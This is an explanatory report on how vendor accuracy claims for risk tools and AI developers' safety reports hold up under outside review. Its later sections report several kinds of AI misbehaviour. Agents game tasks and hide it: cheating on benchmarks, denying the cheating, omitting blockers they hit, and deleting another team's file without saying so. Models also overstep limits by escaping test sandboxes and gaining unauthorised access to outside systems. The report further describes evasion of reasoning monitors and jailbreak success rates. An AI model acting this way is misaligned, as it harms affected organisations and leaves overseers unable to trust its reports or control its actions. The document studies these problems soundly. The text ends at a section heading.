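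Published tests may also make models look better than they are, because researchers choose which models to test and which results to submit. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, avoided some of this selection by running the tests themselves. They applied 104 published models to patient records from clinical trials, in 158 combinations of model and trial. Where the original AUC was available, the median fell from 0.76 to 0.64, a much larger drop than in published tests.

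About half of that drop came from the narrower mix of patients in clinical trials, who resemble one another and are therefore harder to rank by risk. To separate this effect from errors in the models, Gulati and colleagues calculated the AUC each model would have achieved in the trial if all its predicted risks had been exactly right. The fall from the original AUC to this figure reflects the mix of patients, and any further fall reflects errors in the model.

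Those errors could affect treatment. For 91% of the models, using the model would have been worse than treating everyone or treating no one at one or more plausible thresholds. Adjusting the models to local data greatly reduced this risk.

### Most tools have no independent test

Most of the models in the same reviews had no external validation. Of the 127 models in the 2015 study, 32 (25%) had been externally validated, 22 (17%) of them by entirely different authors. Wessler and colleagues found no external validation for 58% of the heart disease models. This lack of testing is less alarming than it sounds, because many of these models were academic exercises that no hospital ever used.

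Reviews of medical imaging software cover commercial products, which are a better comparison for the six cases. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) looked for published studies of 173 AI products on sale in Europe. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) did the same for software that analyses images of the eye. The newest count is in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) and covers products that look for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer.

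| Type of product | Products | With no peer-reviewed study | Share of studies independent of the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology, to March 2023 | 173 | 34% | 45% |
| Eye imaging | 36 | 19% | 37% |
| Lung nodules, to January 2025 | 16 | 38% | 45% |

(The 45% for radiology covers the 421 studies added since an earlier count in 2020.)

A larger share of radiology products now have peer-reviewed studies than in 2020, when 64% had none. But the share of studies independent of the vendor has fallen slightly from 49% in 2020, so the new evidence has not come mainly from independent researchers. European regulators require clinical evidence before a product goes on sale, but that evidence is not public.

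None of the three reviews reports what share of products have at least one independent study. For radiology, it can be at most 66%, the share with any study at all, and it is probably well below that. Eight of the 36 eye products had just one study. The studies mostly tested accuracy, and none of the 60 on lung nodules measured whether patients did better.

Industry involvement does not always produce better figures. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, a meta-analysis, found a pooled sensitivity of 94% in four industry-funded studies and 89% in eleven others, but specificity was lower with industry funding, at 86% compared with 90%. These figures imply diagnostic odds ratios of roughly 96 and 73. The gap is smaller than it looks, because tests with equal sensitivity and specificity would reach those ratios at about 91% and 90% correct. The funded studies may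 simply have used a setting that flagged more scans.

### The usual gap and the unknown failure rate

For a medical risk model, a buyer should expect the AUC to drop by about 0.05 on new patients, and by more if they differ much from the patients the model was developed on. Tests by outsiders may come out 0.01 to 0.03 lower than tests by people who helped to build the model. In violence prediction, the difference may be closer to 0.1. Individual products vary widely around these averages. In Patel and colleagues' review, Epic's figures differed from the pooled outside results by 0.01 to 0.15.

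These figures don't show what share of vendors' claims fail, because that depends on what counts as failure and on how untested models would perform. If a fall of at least 0.03 in AUC counts, 19 of the 32 externally tested models in the 2015 study failed. Nobody had externally tested the other 95, so the failure rate among all 127 could be anywhere from 15%, if all of those would have passed, to 90%, if none would have.

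The tested models can't narrow this range because they are not a random sample. Wessler and colleagues found that models built on more patients were more likely to be tested externally, which suggests that the untested ones may be worse. But outsiders may seek out products they already suspect, which would make the tested ones look worse than average.

The pooled studies also cover only claims about prediction. The Michigan agency based its claim on a rising number of fraud findings, so there was no original AUC to compare with a later one. Even a complete set of external validations would leave out claims like this.

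## What caused the gaps

The claims in the six cases failed in different ways. Chicago's police superintendent gave figures that could not all be true of the same list. Epic's accuracy figure was probably correct for the test the company had run, but that test did not measure what hospitals cared about. Michigan's agency had no accuracy figure and cited a rise in accusations instead.

Most of the claims had more than one weakness. The table lists the most serious one for each claim, with Rotterdam and Amsterdam in separate rows.

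| Case | Claim | Test | Main cause | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago's list | Over 70% of people shot were on it | Newspaper's analysis of the released scores | Hit rate and list size came from different lists | No comment on the figure |
| PredPol | Patrols using its forecasts cut crime by 7.4% | Crime totals from the same trial; city inspector general's review | Nobody randomised patrol time | "Virtually impossible" to credit one cause |
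| COMPAS | Predicts reoffending well | Comparison with a two-fact formula | No simple rule as a baseline | The formula was overfitted |
| Michigan | Fivefold rise in suspected fraud | Appeals and the agency's own re-reviews | Counted accusations, right or wrong | Vendor: it worked as the state intended |
| Rotterdam | 50% better than random selection | City auditors; journalists' tests of the model | Labels from unrepresentative investigations | Accepted the findings |
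| Amsterdam | Fairer and more accurate than caseworkers | City's pilot on live applications | Training cases unlike real applications | Ended the project |
| Epic | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | University of Michigan study | Took sepsis and its timing from doctors' actions | The hospital's threshold was too low |

### Outcomes taken from the records

Developers need thousands of cases with known outcomes, and the cheapest source is whatever an agency already writes down, such as arrests, reported crimes or billing codes. Suppose that 10% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a burglary in a given year, and that police catch 60% of the burglars in one and 30% in the other. If police never arrest the wrong person, a score fitted to arrests will put the risk at 6% in the first neighbourhood and 3% in the second. In general, such a score estimates

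recorded rate = true rate × share of true cases that reach the records.

If a risk score is trained on arrest records that misrepresent who offends, next year's arrests will have the same distortion, so the score will look well calibrated. Even an independent evaluator won't find the problem by testing the score on more arrest records. The evaluator needs a separate measure of the outcome, such as a confidential survey about offending. COMPAS is vulnerable to this problem, though nobody knows how much it matters there. For sepsis, clinical criteria were an alternative to billing codes, and Epic adopted them for the second version of its sepsis model.

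Rotterdam had a different problem, which was that it had no results at all for people it never investigated. This is easier to fix than uneven arrests because a city can investigate a random sample of people and test the model on that sample alone.

### The Most Serious Violence tool

The main accuracy figure claimed for a police tool in England was wrong because its developers had made a mistake in assembling their data. The National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS) was a project to build analytical tools for several police forces, led by West Midlands Police with funding from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. Its Most Serious Violence tool scored people already known to the police on how likely they were to commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within two years.

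In November 2019 the developers took the tool to an ethics committee that advises the force. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) describes the tool as "nearly ready for operationalisation". The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs included a person's age, the severity of their recorded crimes, mentions of knives in intelligence reports, and links to other people in police records.

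The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *NDAS* (2019), the slides for the same meeting, gives the results. At its strictest setting, the tool flagged 136 people in the West Midlands, 74 of whom (54%) were later charged with such an offence. In West Yorkshire, it flagged 134 people, 99 of whom (74%) were charged.

The project's headline result was selective even before anyone discovered the mistake. An overview slide gave only a "73% precision rate" (precision is another name for PPV). That was West Yorkshire's figure, the better of the two forces' results at the strictest setting, where the tool found only 14% of the area's future offenders. At the same setting in the West Midlands, it found 6%. A looser setting there found 31%, but only 18% of the people it flagged went on to offend.

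It was also remarkably good for such a rare event. After the developers removed people with only minor records, the West Midlands data covered about 1.1 million people, of whom 1,177 went on to commit such an offence, or roughly 1 in 940. A list on which more than half do so is about 500 times as concentrated. (The true multiple was probably lower, because the test seems to have covered only people with a recently recorded crime.)

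The developers had taken sensible precautions. They trained the model on records from before 2014 and tested it on data from 2015 and 2016. Someone outside the project reviewed the method, but that person came from the project's delivery partner, apparently the consulting firm Accenture, whose copyright notice is on the slides. The developers also asked a forensic psychologist whether the inputs made clinical sense. They called an independent evaluation "critical" but were still looking for someone to do it.

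Four months later, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to WMP Ethics Committee, March 2020* (2020) reported that the tool did not work. Preparing it for live use had revealed a coding error in "the definition of the training dataset". The available data were not enough to identify people before a first gun or knife offence "with any degree of precision". The Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to the WMP Ethics Committee July 2020* (2020) withdrew the 54% and 74% figures and put the real precision at "significantly lower".

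Neither paper explains exactly what the error was. Leakage, which also affected Epic's sepsis model, is a plausible explanation. To build this kind of dataset, developers pick a date for each person, calculate the inputs from records before that date, and look for an offence only after it. Several of the tool's main inputs covered the previous month. If the code set the date too late for people who offended, that month would include the arrest and the reports that followed, and the model would be identifying offenders from records of the offence itself.

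The code may instead have failed to remove people who had already committed such an offence, so many of the "first" offences were repeat ones. The developers later found that precision improved markedly when they dropped the first-offence and weapon conditions. This fits the explanation, but predicting a more common outcome also tends to raise precision. Testing on later years would not have revealed either mistake if the same code had prepared both sets of records.

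### What the corrected tool added

The developers then changed the target to any serious violent offence, including repeat offences and those without a weapon. About 1.9% of some 400,000 people would commit one, so the tool was now predicting a less rare outcome.

They also compared the tool with the force's existing method, which many vendors avoid doing. In a reconstruction from past data, the method used for a knife-crime scheme called Project Guardian selected 65 people, and 24 of them (37%) committed serious violence within two years. The tool rated 29 of the 65 as elevated risk, and 13 of those (45%) did so.

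That looks like an improvement, but 11 of the other 36 people (31%) also committed serious violence, and with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Concentrating on the 29 would also have drawn attention away from 11 of the 24 future offenders. The developers called the results preliminary and said the model was not ready for use.

The ethics committee unanimously advised rejecting the project. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's minutes, *Ethics Committee* (2020), members still lacked enough information on how the tool improved existing decisions, why its accuracy was sufficient, and what would protect young people from harmful interventions. They had raised these concerns more than once.

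The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022), a later paper by the project team on a different tool, attributes the pause to "the inclusion of predictive analytics" and does not mention the coding error. It still credits the phase that produced the withdrawn figures with demonstrating NDAS's ability to provide "actionable insights". A reader could reasonably conclude that the model had worked and that the objections were purely ethical.

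### Missing denominators and weak baselines

An accurate percentage can mislead when readers don't know what it is a percentage of. The ethics committee saw a small example with another NDAS tool, which searched police reports for signs of modern slavery. In a written exchange in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020), one member took a figure of about 60% to mean that 60 of every 100 cases reviewed would be correctly identified as modern slavery. The developers replied that the figure, 60.6%, was the tool's recall (its sensitivity), and that the tool missed 17.02% of modern slavery cases.

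Those two numbers cannot both describe the same group. A tool that finds 60.6% of real cases misses 39.4% of them, so the 17% presumably has a larger denominator, such as all the reports tested. The smaller number made the tool look better, but this seems more like confusion than an attempt to mislead. The developers offered to report three counts in future: how many people the tool should identify out of a stated population, how many of those it would identify wrongly, and how many real cases it would miss. These counts would also have revealed the problem with Chicago's claim about shooting victims, because they require a list of known size.

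A system also looks better when its maker compares it with a weak baseline, as Rotterdam did with random selection. An AUC alone doesn't compare a system with any alternative, so buyers of COMPAS could not use it to tell whether a simpler rule would do as well.

### New populations and new versions

A score can fail in a new place even if the original test was sound, for instance because the same symptom means something different there. The pooled medical studies suggest that a modest loss of accuracy is normal.

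Amsterdam's problem was more avoidable, because the city could have compared its training cases with the share of applicants that caseworkers normally flagged. The Most Serious Violence tool had a similar mismatch, since about 10% of the people in its training data were offenders and the real share was far smaller. If its scores had been true probabilities, at least 60% of the people in the West Midlands who scored above 60% should have offended, but 18% did. Scores with this problem can still rank people by risk, but it is dangerous to read them as probabilities of offending.

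Vendors can also release new versions faster than outsiders can test them. The large multi-site test of Epic's second sepsis model, for example, came out four years after the model. Vendors can therefore often say truthfully that an evaluation tested an old version. That may be a good answer, as it partly was for Epic, but only once somebody has tested the new version. No outsider tested Chicago's versions 2 to 5.

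### Predictions that nobody could use

The number of bad outcomes a score prevents depends on more than accuracy:

outcomes prevented = people flagged × PPV × share acted on × chance that the action works.

Suppose a police force flags 100 people, 45 of whom would otherwise commit a serious violent offence. If officers reach half of those flagged and the intervention works one time in ten, the force prevents about two offences. Doubling the PPV to 90% would prevent about two more, as would reaching everyone on the original list, but a higher PPV would make no difference if officers reached nobody.

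Chicago's first list and Plainfield's forecasts both came close to that last situation. Vendors advertise the PPV because they control it and can measure it from records. The last two terms depend on the deployer, so each side can blame the other for a poor result.

### Secrecy, money and prestige

Although secrecy rarely causes errors, it can delay their correction, as it may have done with Epic's sepsis model and Rotterdam's welfare model.

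Other buyers cannot learn from a failure that isn't disclosed. Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* reports that at least two risk models in a programme run by Avon and Somerset Police were "quietly abandoned" after staff at Bristol City Council decided they could no longer trust them. Government inspectors and independent reviewers had criticised a lack of transparency about parts of the programme.

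Good results can attract funding before anyone outside the project has checked them. In July 2019, the Home Office gave West Midlands Police another £5 million to continue testing NDAS (Thompson, 2019, *Force given another £5 million to test predictive policing technology*). The project had already finished the phase that produced the faulty precision figures, but nobody reported the error until March 2020. There is no evidence that the figures secured the grant, but a project with good results and new funding has little reason to look for problems.

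Public bodies can feel this pressure even when they have nothing to sell, but they can resist it. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's minutes show that at the July 2020 meeting, the force's own Data Analytics Lab said it could not predict violence from reports of community tension and had dropped the idea. The committee congratulated the lab. Dropping a project is easier before anyone has announced a success.

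### Honest mistakes and bad faith

Nearly all the errors favoured the vendors. Selective checking can produce this pattern without any dishonesty, even though honest mistakes would be expected in both directions. Developers tend to look for bugs when a model does badly and not when it does well, so they are more likely to miss errors that improve the result.

The Most Serious Violence tool may be an example. The reviewer had recommended training on equal numbers of offenders and non-offenders. When the team did this, precision fell sharply, and the team attributed the fall to the data it had to discard. It may well have been right, but it would probably have done less to explain a sharp rise.

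Most of the causes described so far don't require bad faith. Changes in population, convenient proxies and weak follow-up would affect an honest vendor too, and even careful people can miss leakage and bad labels. A selective headline is more ambiguous because somebody has to choose it, but people often choose the most impressive number without thinking of it as deception.

Dates and documents would be better evidence of intent. Emails or test logs can show whether a vendor knew about a problem when it repeated the claim. A plan written before the test can show whether the vendor chose the measure after seeing the results. Whether a correction reaches the people who heard the original claim is also useful evidence.

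By these standards, NDAS does fairly well on the coding error, which its developers found and reported themselves, and less well on the later paper that omitted it. That paper covered the tool's history in only about a sentence, so the omission may have been innocent. Michigan looks worse because the agency continued despite adverse rulings from judges and, according to one official's testimony, an internal warning. Chicago's literally true but misleading statement about gangs is also hard to attribute to carelessness. None of this proves that anyone knowingly published a false accuracy figure.

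### What insiders could have caught

Developers could have found many of these problems before launch by running the score silently on live cases, storing the results where staff could not see them, and waiting for the outcomes. Later records cannot leak into the inputs of a silent run because they don't exist when the score is calculated. A silent run would have exposed the Most Serious Violence tool's error, though only after two years, because the tool predicted that far ahead. It would also have revealed Amsterdam's threshold problem without affecting any applicants.

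It would not have fixed Epic's original model, because doctors' orders come before the formal onset of sepsis. The testers also have to discard scores produced after the doctor acts, which requires someone to ask what the hospital wants the warning for.

Insiders could have asked that question, but a team that has spent years working on an outcome and a measure is poorly placed to notice that both are wrong. The West Midlands committee did not find the coding error, and could hardly have found it from briefing papers. But its members kept asking what the tool would add to what the police already did, which they could ask without seeing the code.

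Outside evaluation is also more useful when people inside a company or agency already know whether a system works, because better internal testing will not help buyers if managers can withhold the results.

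## How AI developers' safety reports have fared under outside review

AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models, publish much more about their own tests than the makers of the risk scores did. OpenAI and Anthropic issue a system card with each major model, a document describing its capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with the conclusions but have been much less satisfied with the evidence.

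### What developers claim

A developer may claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, that it rarely misbehaves, or that safeguards would prevent harm. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses the model's biological, chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities against the levels High and Critical, and describes the safeguards.

Most public safety data on AI models come from developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

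Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers three threats: misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend), AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part makes eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", broadly the skills to do harm without getting caught. Another is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". If that claim is wrong, Anthropic thinks its defences are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm.

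Anthropic gives four arguments for rating unnoticed misalignment "very unlikely", based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. On each argument alone, it rates such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining the arguments justifies "very unlikely" only if they can fail separately. Suppose a serious flaw would escape each of two checks one time in five. It would escape both one time in 25 if the checks fail independently, but one time in five if they fail for the same reason, such as models behaving better whenever they recognise a test.

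Reviewers cannot compare a safety report's conclusion about catastrophic risk with outcomes, as testers did for sepsis and rearrest, because the catastrophe has not happened. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

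### METR's review of the misalignment argument

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI are on track to lose control of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The researchers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but they agreed mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended.

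Outside reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In the terms used for risk scores, they doubted the assessment's sensitivity, and a reassuring result from an insensitive test is weak evidence of safety. If, to use invented figures, Anthropic's methods gave a verdict of "low risk" for 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones, that verdict would raise the odds that a model is safe by a factor of only 95/80, or about 1.2.

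The public report left out some of the most important evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version had no way to find this out. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing how a monitor fails could help someone evade it.

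Direct tests of monitoring have also found weaknesses. In a March 2026 exercise listed by METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October, with help from a Redwood Research employee, also found several. People hired to look for vulnerabilities usually find some, so these results don't show how easily a model could evade monitoring, but they make it harder to rely on monitoring as the main defence.

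The October review was "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's report, so the reviewers could judge whether the results supported the conclusion but not whether Anthropic had described the results correctly. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback and did not alter their conclusions. The veto power still matters when judging such reviews in general, because readers can't know about reviews that a developer blocks.

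### How firm is "limited capabilities"?

METR's agreement depended heavily on what the models could not do, which is hard to establish. In June, METR (2026) ran a pre-release test of Mythos 5, one of the main models covered by the August report. The test used 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, including some that no public model it had previously tested had solved. Mythos 5 solved some of those, and the 38 tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

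METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. Its results also fitted the existing trend, and Anthropic supplied a little more evidence for the same conclusion. METR wanted more time, tests and information to give a more confident answer. Because the review tested research and coding ability rather than covert harm, it does not directly confirm or undermine the October judgement, but it shows that "limited" was partly an inference from trends and from what the developer chose to share.

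A low risk that depends on limited capabilities also lasts only as long as the limits do. By mid-November, Anthropic had already published a system card for a successor, Mythos 5.2. (That card reports how often the model seems to recognise tests but offers little on how this changes its behaviour, as cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains.)

Anthropic had conceded some of METR's points in advance. Its report's stated limitations include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that the relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models grow. Its estimate of the risk had also risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described a similar risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's estimate was still "very low" in February 2026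 and became "low" in August.

Five days before METR's review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. They also received company hardware and office space, and Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analyses, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). The October reviewers started work before this arrangement and did not have the new access.

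### Two reviews of the claims about automated research

In May, METR had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report, but it was persuaded by evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

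Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This was probably a mistake, but it favoured the company's conclusion, and one answer can matter in a small survey. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before automating it completely.

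Anthropic responded by preparing changes to its report. METR reviewed both versions and advised readers to consult its review of the original.

The November review had much better access. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If so, the warning should already have sounded, even though the danger itself was still some way off. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report, which makes the two reports harder to compare. (Equivant's changing standard for a "good" AUC caused the same difficulty with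 COMPAS.)

Giving evaluators more access did not let the public see more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss.

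Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it, so another expert might have read it differently. The assessment did give outsiders a finding that was unflattering to Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown.

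Most of METR's published reviews of developers' risk arguments concern Anthropic, so other companies' arguments may have faults that nobody has looked for as closely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the main exception, a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw reasoning.

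### Was Mythos really a leap in hacking?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a "leap" in the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It restricted access to selected organisations, which would use the model to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to exaggerate as well as a safety reason for caution.

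Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on the two skills separately. The researchers combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of the ability to exploit known weaknesses. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

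Some sceptics had pointed out that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored about the same on several benchmarks. Epoch AI found that this was because some of the tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others were too easy for both models to show much difference. Chicago's police and Epic had complained that outsiders tested old versions of their systems. In this case the complaint would have been right, because the released version of Mythos Preview was much stronger than the early one.

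Epoch AI did not run its own tests of the model, and some of its scores came from the developers. One benchmark that contributed to the jump was Anthropic's own. But the claim about exploiting weaknesses held up in direct tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. On one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it once.

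The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. As with Michigan's fraud findings, the larger count could come from more searching rather than a better detector, although here the vulnerabilities were real.

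A better comparison would give old and new models the same budget on the same code. The closest example was Mythos Preview's test on curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had already scanned. The model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems to "any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier tools were already very good. The result could also mean that curl had few flaws left for even a much better model to find.

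In its review, Epoch AI confirmed half of Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview and qualified the rest. It concluded that the model's advantage in finding weaknesses probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

### How often agents cheat

Several developers now sell agents, models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision. Agents sometimes meet the criteria for success without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

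In December, Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. That benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

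The rates differed enormously among the 20 models tested. These are some of the lowest and highest:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

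OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The two Google models show that a developer's name does not reliably predict how any one of its models behaves.

The figures are averages over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% could mean that it cheats consistently in one scenario or occasionally in all of them. The difference matters to customers because a model that cheats consistently in one scenario might do so on every run of a particular job.

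The result for OpenAI broadly supports the company's own account. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. Gray Swan's researchers wrote their own tests and keep the items private so that developers can't train on them. This also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the scenarios are fair or what counted as cheating.

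An earlier government test is compatible with this finding, although its result sounds much worse. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs, if the runs are independent, so knowing that all five cheated gives little idea of how often they do it. The refusal to admit it is perhaps more worrying, since it suggests that asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out.

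The tracker also tests safeguards by trying to trick models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, Gray Swan puts the chance of success in a single attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt had the same independent chance, someone would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. This probably overstates the risk, because a company can block a user who keeps trying, and getting past a safeguard is a long way from building a weapon. But a developer that claims its safeguards are adequate needs to state how many attempts they have to withstand.

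### When developers publish bad news

Developers have also reported results that made them look worse. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month, because the model fell short of company standards in internal alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

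OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and disclosed that some results had got worse. In two tests, its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The system card calls this "blocker deception". OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The card, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

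From May 2025, Anthropic had filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The company disclosed in its August report that for 11 months these filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Tests of the filters themselves would not have revealed this gap, because Anthropic had not switched the filters on for these platforms.

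Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists further disclosures, including that Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and that, in one instance, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring.

Such admissions are good evidence that a company does not publish only flattering results, but they don't show that it has found every problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

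Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The fourth had come to light while Anthropic was preparing for METR's outside review, before METR had examined anything, so the preparation alone corrected the company's count. The wider search relied on Claude to judge Claude models, which is a reason for someone else to check a sample.

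In all four incidents, the evaluators had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later walked the letter back, and that Amodei agreed it could have been handled better.

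Anthropic had been able to attribute this kind of behaviour to a faulty set-up until AISI, an outside tester, found a fifth case that misconfiguration does not explain. AISI gave Mythos 5 a challenge on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published its follow-up, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent report by AISI. The 21% rate comes from one challenge and has a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%, so it is weak evidence of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

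## How much weight a developer's own safety report can bear

The failures of risk scores are a good reason to check AI developers' safety reports, but they don't show how often to expect those reports to be wrong. All six cases are known failures, and nobody knows what share of vendors' claims fail overall. Whether sepsis alerts are a useful comparison for AI models depends on whether the same causes of failure are present at AI companies.

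### Why the lesson might carry over

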